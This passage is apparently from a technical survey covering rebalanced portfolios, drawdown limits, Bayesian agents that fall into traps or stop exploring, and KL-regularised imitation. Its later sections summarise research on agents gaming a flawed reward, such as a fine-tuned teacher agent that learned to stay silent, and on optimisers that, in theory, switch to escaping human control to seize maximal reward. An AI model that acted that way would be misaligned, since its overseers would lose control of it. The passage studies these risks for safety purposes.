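Keeping constant proportions requires constant trading, and *The Impact of Proportional Transaction Costs on Systematically Generated Portfolios* (2019) warns that even small costs can do great damage to a portfolio that rebalances often. This is because the gain from rebalancing shrinks faster than the cost as price moves get smaller. Suppose a stock repeatedly rises by 1% and falls back. Rebalancing to half stock and half cash gains 0.0025% every two periods and requires trading about 0.25% of the investor's wealth in each period. A cost above 0.5% of the amount traded turns the gain into a loss. With moves of 10%, the break-even cost is almost 5%.

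Cover and Ordentlich suspected that, with trading costs, no strategy could match the best rebalanced portfolio's growth rate. Blum and Kalai proved that one can. They charge a commission c on every purchase, which can also stand for buying and selling costs added together. A portfolio close to b\* then loses slightly more to commission than b\* does, and the extra loss has the same effect in the proof as lengthening the investment from n to (1 + c)n periods. The bound becomes

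universal wealth / S\* ≥ 1 / ((1 + c)n + 1)^(m−1).

With two assets, 5,000 periods and a 2% commission on both purchases and sales, the factor rises only from 5,001 to 5,201, so the guarantee is almost as strong. But the best rebalanced portfolio now pays commission too, which may greatly reduce the wealth the guarantee refers to.

The large gains disappeared when Blum and Kalai tested the universal portfolio on 22 years of New York stock data with monthly rebalancing and a 2% commission on each purchase and sale. On one of two sets of stocks, it still did significantly better than the average stock. Rebalancing less often helped, especially when commissions were high. Blum and Kalai also prove that, without knowing the future, no strategy can match the growth rate of a portfolio that rebalances only on the most profitable days.

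Some rebalanced portfolios have kept their advantage after realistic trading costs. Malladi and Stanoyevitch studied 181 stocks from 1970 to 2023 and compared equal weighting with weighting by market value, which needs much less trading. Equal weighting earned between 1.15 and 1.88 percentage points more a year, depending on the assumed cost, and stayed ahead until costs reached 7.28% of turnover. The study supports one rebalanced portfolio but does not test Cover's average over all of them.

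### Losses the guarantee permits

The universal portfolio's wealth is an average of the rebalanced portfolios' wealth, so it can never exceed the best one's. If the best rebalanced portfolio loses 99%, the universal portfolio loses at least 99%.

Suppose the only assets are two stocks, and each day a coin toss decides which one loses 10% while the other stays the same. Any investor who cannot foresee the tosses loses an average of 5% a day, which leaves about 1% of the starting money after 90 days. The guarantee does not prevent this loss. If the best rebalanced portfolio had 1% of its money left after 90 days, the guarantee would allow the universal portfolio to have only 0.01%. Blum and Kalai use a more extreme version of this market in their proof about selective rebalancing.

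The guarantee also doesn't usefully limit how far wealth can fall along the way. Cover points out that the order of the returns doesn't affect the universal portfolio's final wealth, because reordering them leaves every Sₙ(b) unchanged. He remarks that the crash of 1929 would have done no more damage than the same bad days scattered among good ones. But this is true only of wealth at the end of the period. If the stock in the first example halves ten times in a row and then doubles ten times, the investor still finishes with $2.34, but halfway through the account is down to 18 cents. An investor who has to sell at that point to repay a loan or cover living expenses misses the recovery.

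As in the horse race, money kept in cash puts a floor under wealth. In a more general version of his method, Cover splits the starting money equally among all subsets of the assets. With cash and one stock, a third of the money stays in cash permanently, so wealth never falls below a third of its starting value. With cash and nine stocks, the permanent cash share is only 1/1,023. An investor can set aside more, but the floor is still tied to the starting wealth, so someone whose $1 has grown to $135 can lose almost all of it.

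### Limiting the fall from a peak

Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, shows how to limit the fall in wealth from its highest level so far. If an investor will accept a fall of at most 20%, the cushion is the amount by which current wealth exceeds 80% of the peak. Hsieh proves that the limit holds on every possible path if and only if, in each period, the largest possible loss after costs is no greater than the cushion.

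Suppose a stock can lose at most 10% in a day. An investor at a peak of $100 has a cushion of $20 and may hold up to $200 of the stock, if borrowing is possible. At $85 the cushion is $5 and the maximum holding is $50. The rule prevents ruin, but at $80 the investor must sell everything, and since cash earns nothing in this model, wealth stays at $80 from then on.

Fixed proportions do badly under such a limit. To guarantee a fall of no more than 20% over 252 trading days, a constantly rebalanced portfolio must never be able to lose more than 0.089% in a day. It would have to hold less than 1% of its wealth in the stock, and the permitted share shrinks towards zero as the horizon lengthens. The portfolios in Cover's benchmark therefore break any limit of this kind if they hold a fixed share of something that can keep falling.

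Hsieh compared the two approaches in simulations based on 2,910 days of returns, from January 2015 to July 2026, for a fund of large US companies and a fund of long-term US government bonds. For every limit tested between 5% and 60%, a policy based on the cushion had a higher estimated expected return than the best fixed proportions. But the investor must know in advance how bad a single period can be, which Cover's method does not require. The simulations treated the observed returns as the only possible ones, so a day worse than any in the record could break the limit.

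*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) proposes a weaker kind of protection that applies to losses in general, not just investment losses, and holds even if an opponent chooses the data. It limits conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst losses, for example the worst 5%. Ordinary regret bounds do not apply directly to this average because it is not a sum of losses from separate periods. The method adds a variable that turns the problem into one where these bounds apply, and it keeps the average below a chosen target plus an error that tends to zero over time. The error can be large at first, and for an investor who reinvests everything, a large early loss reduces all later wealth.

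## When actions change what happens next: traps and untested predictions

Cover's investor sees how every stock performed, including the ones the portfolio did not hold. Most agents learn less. A doctor who prescribes one drug does not find out how the patient would have done on another. An agent whose actions affect what happens next observes only the results of the actions it took, and log loss scores only the predictions about those results.

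A mixture can still describe this situation if each component gives probabilities for what would follow any sequence of actions. Let a be the actions the agent took, and e the observations and rewards that followed. Then

ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e | a), summed over all components.

Dominance holds for any sequence of actions, so the log-loss regret against ν never exceeds ln(1/w(ν)). But with two possible actions at each step, there are about a million action sequences over 20 steps. A plug-in agent has to compare its predictions for all of them before it chooses, and it can test only the predictions for the sequence it follows.

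### Two doors

Suppose an agent can choose between two doors. Door A gives a reward of 0.5 per step for as long as the agent stays with it. Door B gives a reward of either 1 on every step or 0 on every step, and an agent that goes through it can never leave. If the reward is 0, door B is a trap, meaning an inescapable state in which the agent permanently loses value.

In the first case, B gives no reward, but the mixture puts a weight of 0.9 on the good possibility. The expected reward at B under the mixture is therefore 0.9 per step, so the agent goes in. Its first reward is 0, which had a probability of 0.1 under the mixture, so the log loss is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The true possibility now has all the posterior weight, and every later prediction is perfect. But the agent will always get 0.5 less reward per step than an agent that stayed at A.

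In the second case, B gives a reward of 1, but the mixture assigns that possibility a weight of only 0.1. The agent therefore expects 0.1 per step at B and stays at A. Both components correctly predict a reward of 0.5 there, so the agent never makes a wrong prediction, the weights never change, and it forever earns 0.5 less per step than it would at B.

| What B pays | Mixture's weight on B being good | Agent's choice | Log-loss regret after 1,000 steps (nats) | Reward after 1,000 steps | Informed agent's reward | Decision regret |
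|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | B | 2.3 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.1 | A | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

An agent acts on predictions that are too optimistic, so it discovers those errors. But a prediction that is too pessimistic can go uncorrected forever, because the agent avoids the action that would test it.

Much of the harm here comes from the lock on door B. If the agent could leave after one step, the optimist would lose 0.5 once and go back to A. The pessimist would also have a reason to try B. A one-step trial has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and a 10% chance of gaining 0.5 on every step, so it is worthwhile for an agent that plans more than nine steps ahead.

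### What the agent learns about its own policy

A prediction is on-policy if it concerns what will happen under the policy the agent is following, and off-policy if it concerns some other policy. The log-loss guarantee leads to a strong result for on-policy predictions. Let V(π, μ) be the value of a policy π under the truth, meaning its average future reward with later rewards usually counting for less. Let V(π, ξ) be the value that the mixture predicts. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that if the truth is one of the components and the agent follows π, then with probability 1

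V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0.

The proof starts from dominance, which implies that when both distributions describe the results of π, any event that is possible under the truth is also possible under the mixture. A classical theorem then implies that the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event over the whole future tends to zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values of π under the two distributions cannot differ by more than that.

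However, the gap between V(π, μ) and the value of the best policy may never shrink. If the mixture underestimates the value of another policy, the agent may never follow that policy and never discover the error. The pessimist at door A predicts the value of its own policy perfectly from the first step, but that value stays 0.5 below the best policy's value.

### Priors that fix behaviour in advance

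AIXI, the agent that plans under Solomonoff's mixture, also has this problem. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly it can behave under an unfortunate prior. Changing the universal computer adds only a constant to the bound on prediction error, but it can change AIXI's actions completely.

Their main example is a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow any computable policy π that someone has chosen in advance.

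1. Start with a universal mixture ξ. Add an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays 0 for ever after the first departure from π.
2. Give this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε), and leave the original mixture with ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number.
3. As long as the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so experience never changes their weights.
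4. A departure from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore keeps to π whenever it expects π to be worth more than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the threat has 99% of the weight, and the agent follows any chosen policy whose expected reward is more than 1% of the maximum. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict bits, and AIXI keeps to a policy that gets a third of them right, although random guessing would get half right. The threat fails only if the agent looks no further ahead than the next reward.

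The new prior hardly affects the prediction guarantee. It assigns every sequence at least ε/(1 + ε) times the probability the old one did, so it adds at most ln 101, or 4.6 nats (about 7 bits), to the total log loss.

Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that walks into every trap it meets. Any rival to a given policy must act differently from it in some situation. Some computable environment leads to that situation and then gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well in all of them.

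Leike and Hutter call the computers behind their examples, such as the dogmatic prior, unnatural. They hope the examples will help in the search for a natural computer, but they know of no satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal, to judge each computer by how briefly other computers can simulate it, failed because the calculation has no solution. Until someone finds a better criterion, the prediction guarantee gives no reason to expect AIXI to behave well. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* says that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior.

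### Why mixture agents stop exploring

An agent can also miss opportunities under a prior that contains no threats. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example with two actions in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior assigns weight 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and weight 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i ≥ 0. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

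At the start, trying the unfamiliar action once is worth 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the posterior weight on "never pays" becomes 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving reward at step 101, the agent forgoes half the available reward forever. Its log-loss regret stays at 0.68 nats because it keeps correctly predicting the familiar action's reward of 0.5.

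Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can be suboptimal in this way and that no other fixed prior avoids the problem. Leike gives a short proof that uses the on-policy result. It involves a world in which the agent can always collect a reward of 0.5 per step or take a detour that gives no reward. The detour lasts so long that discounting leaves hardly any of the agent's future value after it.

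If the agent took detours forever, the true value of its policy at the start of each one would tend to zero and, by on-policy convergence, so would the mixture's prediction of that value. But the true world's weight in the mixture never falls below its prior weight w, and the agent can collect 0.5 per step in that world, so the best plan under the mixture is always worth at least w/2. This contradiction means the agent must eventually stop taking detours. Suppose a second world is identical until then, but a later detour leads to a reward of 1 per step. The agent behaves the same in both worlds, so it loses half a unit per step in the second. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

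### Trying everything

A natural remedy is to make the agent explore more. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for an agent that must learn to act well in every environment in some class. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value achievable from its current position to shrink to zero. The weak version requires only the average of this gap over time to shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making serious errors, but less and less often.

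Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a randomised policy that meets this standard if the agent's planning horizon is bounded. The agent explores more often when it expects to learn more.

But an agent that meets either standard has to take severe risks. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tried something only ten times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward for ever after an eleventh attempt. An agent that never made this attempt would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The proof assumes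 that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward for ever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring.

Some of the things the agent tries may destroy it. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue. The only other possibility is that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital that keeps pens away from its patients. They prove a similar result for weak asymptotic optimality.

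One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

These standards also count a trapped agent as a success, because they compare it with the best policy from its present position, and no policy can do better from inside a trap. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal. In the two-door example, an agent that goes through door B meets the standards even when B is worthless, while an agent that stays at A when B is good does not.

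Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high. In an online discussion of their paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why they did not then recommend Bayesian agents. The reply was that a Bayesian agent's prior determines how much it explores, and that almost every policy is the best one under some prior. A Bayesian agent may balance learning and safety better than an agent that tries everything, but nothing guarantees that it will find the right balance.

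### Resets and recoverable mistakes

Standard results in reinforcement learning nevertheless promise low decision regret to agents that explore freely. They can do so because they assume that no mistake is permanent. Many of them concern Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. For a process with S states and A actions, a well-known algorithm has regret after T steps of order

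d · S · √(A · T),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, for the hardest pair of states. There is no way back from door B, so d is infinite and the bound is empty. If it took 1,000 steps to get out, the bound would apply, but one mistaken visit would cost 500.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes other forms of the same assumption. Some analyses return the agent to its starting state at regular intervals. Others measure regret only from the states the agent reaches, so an agent in a trap has no further regret.

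*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines recoverability, a condition that applies to more than Markov decision processes. It compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one with an agent that follows the best policy all along. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onward tends to zero as t grows.

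In a recoverable environment with suitable discounting, regret provably grows more slowly than T for any agent whose expected gap from the best available value tends to zero. One such agent uses Thompson sampling. It picks a component at random according to the posterior weights, acts as if that component were true for a while, and then picks again. This keeps the agent from giving up on a possibility too early, but it is dangerous near a trap. Suppose door B is worthless and the mixture gives it a 10% chance of being good. Staying at A does not change the weights, so each pick has a 10% chance of sending the agent through B. The chance that the agent has not gone through B after 44 picks is below 1%, even though the mixture's probability that B is a trap was 90% throughout.

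Recoverability also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. A 1,000-step recovery takes up the entire horizon of an agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead, but only a thousandth of the horizon of one that plans a million steps ahead. Under the usual form of discounting, the horizon stays fixed, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery. The condition is easier to meet if the horizon grows.

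A growing horizon also helps mixture agents. Hutter proved that their value converges to the optimum in finite Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable, if the horizon grows without limit. The agent can then explore the whole process again at any time and lose less and less value by doing so, because the exploration takes up a shrinking share of its horizon. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent on a bad policy.

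Slowly growing regret is still too weak a standard where one error is fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that it makes the average chance of catastrophe per step tend to zero, but not the total chance. For example, suppose an agent that has survived so far has a 1/t chance of disaster on step t, starting from t = 2. Over a million steps these chances average only about 0.0013%, but the agent's chance of surviving every step is one in a million.

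### Why an unaided learner needs an assumption

The two doors show that no learning method can remove the need for some assumption of this kind. Until an agent goes through B, it sees the same rewards whether B is good or worthless, so the time at which it enters cannot depend on which is true. Every step at A costs 0.5 if B is good, and every step inside B costs 0.5 if B is worthless. Over T steps, the expected regret in the two cases therefore satisfies

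regret if B is good + regret if B is worthless = 0.5 · T.

At least one of the two must be 0.25 · T or more. This applies to every policy, including randomised ones, however much computing power it has. Choosing a different prior only moves the loss from one case to the other. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses the name "Heaven or Hell" for a similar problem, in which one action leads to high reward for ever and the other leads to low reward for ever.

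An agent can avoid this result only if it has some information about actions it has not tried. Its designers might tell it which actions are dangerous, give it a policy they know to be safe, or let it consult a mentor. The abstaining agent in *Learning When Not to Learn* has no mentor, but it knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

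These facts limit how much an experiment can lose. If acting earns a reward of 0.5 in the familiar situation and the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance from it, then acting at a distance of 2 loses at most 1.5 on average. The agent experiments only within a certain distance, which it sets based on how many steps it has, and it stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, its regret grows more slowly than T. The bound gets exponentially worse as the number of features grows, so it is useful only when few features describe a situation. It would not help at door B, which resembles nothing the agent has tried.

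## When the mixture supplies the actions: imitation and optimisation

An agent that cannot safely find out what is behind door B could copy a trusted person who already knows which doors to avoid. It would do this by sampling its actions from a mixture trained to predict that person's actions. The truth μ is then the person's policy.

### The direction of KL divergence

Suppose a clerk approves payments for a company and would never send its whole balance to an outside account. The mixture gives her true policy a prior weight of 0.001. The remaining 0.999 goes to a rival policy that matches hers on every domestic payment but empties the account at the first request in a foreign currency. The training records contain only domestic payments, so they don't change the weights. When the first foreign-currency request arrives, an imitator that samples its action from the mixture empties the account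 with probability 0.999.

Dominance allows this. If E is an event that the person never causes, then μ(not E) = 1 and

ξ(not E) ≥ w(μ) · μ(not E) = w(μ), so ξ(E) ≤ 1 − w(μ).

The clerk example reaches this limit exactly. The inequality ensures that the imitator does anything the person might do with at least w(μ) times the person's probability, but it hardly restricts what else the imitator might do.

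KL(μ‖ξ) averages over the clerk's actions, and here it equals ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, the most that the regret bound permits. KL(ξ‖μ) averages over the imitator's actions, and it is infinite because the imitator may do something to which the clerk's policy assigns probability 0. A finite KL(ξ‖μ) would rule out such actions, but training on log loss makes KL(μ‖ξ) small instead.

Designers cannot simply train on the other direction, KL(policy‖expert). *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations are enough to calculate KL(expert‖policy), but calculating KL(policy‖expert) requires access to the expert's policy itself. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves guarantees for agents that stay close to a copied policy, but controls the KL divergence by assuming that candidate policies give every action some minimum probability. A clerk who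 would never empty the account does not fit that assumption, and a smoothed version of the clerk that does fit it would occasionally empty the account.

### Sampling one action after another

An imitator's mistakes also affect what it sees next. Cohen and colleagues' *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes a result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell for tasks that restart every T steps. If a classifier mispredicts the demonstrator's actions at rate ε in the situations the demonstrator meets, an imitator that uses it may make up to T²ε errors per episode, because one error can lead to unfamiliar situations where it errs at every remaining step. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the limit is 10 errors, although the same classifier would make only 0.1 errors on average while watching the demonstrator. The result also assumes restarts, which a driving agent with only one car does not get.

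The imitator's designers must also decide whether its own past actions count as evidence about the person. They do count when a language model writes text, because each sampled word becomes part of the context for the next. If past actions count, the whole sequence has distribution ξ, as if the imitator had picked one component at the start, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and followed it throughout. If a component with 1% of the weight is careless at every decision and the others never are, 1% of runs are careless from beginning to end.

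Ignoring the imitator's own actions avoids this false evidence, but it also keeps the weights fixed, so each action has a 1% chance of coming from the careless component. Over a long run, at least one careless action is almost certain. Dominance also weakens, because over n decisions the imitator's probability for a sequence of actions is only guaranteed to be at least w(μ)ⁿ times the person's, rather than w(μ) times.

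Despite these problems, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six opposing arguments, including one Christiano made in 2016. Their conclusion is compatible with the clerk example, which gives an extreme weight to a disastrous rival. If such rivals together have a millionth of the posterior weight, an imitator whose whole sequence follows ξ ends in disaster in about one run in a million.

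### What a KL budget buys

An optimiser can turn a one-in-a-million possibility into a near certainty. Developers add one because pure imitation at best reproduces the person's performance. When they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty of β · KL(π‖ξ), the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

π(x) = ξ(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for the sequence x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and a harmful sequence earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. The optimiser multiplies the odds of the harmful sequence by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A sequence to which the imitator gave a chance of 1 in 22,000 now occurs half the time.

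Developers can instead set a fixed budget for the total KL divergence. Raising an event's probability from p to q, and leaving everything else in proportion, costs

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) nats.

| Event's probability under the imitator | Cost of making it happen half the time (nats) | Cost of making it certain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 22,026 | 4.3 | 10.0 |
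| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

The last row shows why a KL limit is attractive. The penalty measures how far a policy departs from a base policy. If the base policy were the trusted person's own, any finite limit would rule out actions that person never takes. But the base policy is an imitation, and an imitator with little experience of a situation should give every plausible action a nonzero probability.

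An agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to the person it imitates, without the agent being close to the person, as Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In their example, the agent and the imitator are identical, and both take with probability 0.01 an action that the person never takes. KL(agent‖imitator) is then 0 and KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats, but KL(agent‖person) is infinite. KL divergence therefore violates the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two points near a third are near each other.

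The main theorem in the same paper concerns policies that pursue a goal almost as well as possible. It therefore answers the objection that a 1% chance of a bad action may be tolerable and that the infinity could exaggerate the danger.

### A cheap switch after a new event

The theorem uses Solomonoff's mixture as both the imitator and the agent's model of the world, conditioned on a history that begins with the trusted person's actions. The agent has a utility function U with values between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled sum of rewards. An event is unprecedented if it has not yet happened in this history. Examples are the first foreign payment and the arrival of step 1,000,000.

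Suppose an unprecedented event E occurs, and choose any target v below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve according to ξ. Some policy then has an expected utility above v and a total KL divergence from the imitator of less than Δ · ln 2 nats, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(history)) + d bits.

As before, K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. The proof has five steps.

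1. Write a program π\* that searches for a policy with an expected utility above v and follows it. The program needs a description of U and the number v · ξ(history), which tells it when to stop searching.
2. Take any program ν in the mixture and build a variant that behaves like ν until E has happened and like π\* afterwards. This adds at most Δ bits. The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional instructions.
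3. Each extra bit halves a program's prior weight, so the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until E happens the two make identical predictions, and the person's actions cannot change the ratio.
4. Every program in the mixture has a variant of this sort. When E happens, the variants together have more than 2^(−Δ) of the posterior weight, and all of them now predict that the person will behave like π\*.
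5. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions more than 2^(−Δ) times its probability under π\*. This is dominance with the optimiser in the place of the person, so it caps KL(π\*‖ξ) at Δ · ln 2 nats.

The inequality that keeps the mixture's regret low also keeps the KL divergence between the optimising agent and the imitator low. If Δ were 100 bits, for example, switching to optimisation would add at most 69 nats over the agent's whole remaining life, or an average of 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. Δ does not depend on how careful the person was. The agent can also wait for a suitable event before switching, because KL divergence adds up over time and copying the imitator in the meantime adds none.

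The theorem implies danger only if near-optimal policies are harmful, which requires the utility function to be wrong in a way that matters. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the maximum reward for ever by escaping human control and setting its own reward. They suppose that only such strategies achieve near-maximal reward and that the agent can find them. Under these assumptions, an agent that makes the best use of a budget of Δ · ln 2 nats will choose an unsafe policy, even if the people it learned from would never act that way.

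The theorem shows that one policy fits within a budget of Δ · ln 2 nats, so it does not cover agents with smaller budgets. A developer could in principle set the budget below the fewest nats that any switch needs, but K cannot be computed, and a very small budget also removes most of the benefit of optimising.

### Why more data helps so little

In the theorem, more training data makes an imitator more trustworthy only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

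The only unprecedented event the proof uses is the arrival of step T. Describing that event takes about as many bits as describing the number T, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. After a trillion steps, for example, the agent will reach a power of two before the number of steps doubles, and describing that power takes little more than describing its exponent, which is about 40. After a trillion times a trillion steps, the exponent is about 80, which takes roughly one more bit to write. Squaring the number of steps therefore raises the safe budget by about 0.7 nats by this measure. An agent that can wait longer than one doubling may reach a number with an even shorter description.

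Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This supports the claim that new situations keep arising, but it does not show that new simple events run out as slowly in real training data as the theorem allows. A network trained on varied data may also generalise correctly to many situations absent from that data.

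### Other ways to measure distance

Using total variation distance instead can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 lets an optimiser move 1% of the probability from low-reward behaviour to the actions with the highest expected utility. Cohen and colleagues prove that only optimal actions become more likely under such a limit, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person. The agent could therefore empty the account 1% of the time even if the clerk would never do so. The limit does cap the added risk of any event at 1%, so an extremely small limit could still be useful.

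*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gets better results from χ² divergence:

χ²(π‖ξ) = Σ (π(x) − ξ(x))² / ξ(x), summed over all outcomes x.

Making a 1-in-22,026 event certain produces a KL divergence of 10 nats but a χ² divergence of 22,025. A χ² limit of 100 would keep the event's probability at or below about 6.7%. The paper applies the penalty to how often the agent visits each state, rather than to each separate action, and proves that this can guarantee an improvement in the true reward when the agent optimises a correlated substitute. In its tests, policies trained with this penalty earned more true reward in every environment than those trained with the usual penalty on actions. But the penalty still measures distance from the base policy, so if that policy is an imitator that gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, a χ² limit of 100 allows the agent to take that action with certainty.

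### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to see whether a real optimiser would exploit an imitator in this way. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model trained to predict text. It wrote the student's lines in a conversation and served as the base policy for the agent, which wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

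At first they used the standard method, with a fixed penalty per token. The agent either found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty or never learned anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because its agent never learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others.

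With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and silent exchanges use so few tokens that many fit in an episode. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the pattern. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it used almost all of the budget moving towards the same behaviour.

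GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows which teacher it rated better and how often, with 95% margins of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Pair of teachers | Better behaviour | More complex or unpredictable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
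| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also estimate how far the agent strayed from the people whose text trained the model. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain when it would otherwise have a 1 in 22,026 chance. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agent therefore probably diverged from real human behaviour by more than 10 nats, although it diverged from the model by at most 10. This is an informed guess, because nobody can measure the human probabilities directly.

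Retraining the agents on longer conversations, with 512-token episodes and the same total budgets, halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A developer who tracked only the divergence per token would see an improvement even though the behaviour had stayed the same or become worse.

The experiment tests only part of the theorem. The proof relies on behaviour that is simple because it is optimal, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. No unprecedented event triggered the switch, and the outcome was rude rather than catastrophic. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian mixture, although it was trained on log loss. The preprint dates from 2024, and Cohen and colleagues published the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. Both the base model and the automated judge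 are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results provide little evidence of how often a current system would behave this way.

### From Bayesian imitators to trained networks

The theorem relies on an imitator that stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations, but neural networks can be most confident in those situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to copy experts in simulated robot tasks. Each network predicted an average movement and a variance around it. Away from the expert's path, where the network had no data, the predicted variance, and so its uncertainty, collapsed almost to zero.

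An agent incurs a large KL penalty for departing from an overconfident imitator. If the two have the same standard deviation σ and their average movements differ by 1, the KL divergence is 1/(2σ²), which is 50 nats for σ = 0.1 and 5,000 for σ = 0.01. Such a penalty would prevent the low-KL switch in the theorem, but it also ties the agent to poor predictions, and Rudner and colleagues found that training became slow and unstable. They instead used a different type of imitator, whose variance grows away from the data. The agents then learned much better, but this change also restores the uncertainty that an optimiser of a faulty reward could exploit.

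Later work on language models supports the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies what the base model already does. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) reports that it amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) assigned an arbitrary trait to some answers and varied its correlation with the quality that earned reward. In small language models, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread at all, which matches the last row of the cost table, where no budget is large enough to produce an event of probability 0.

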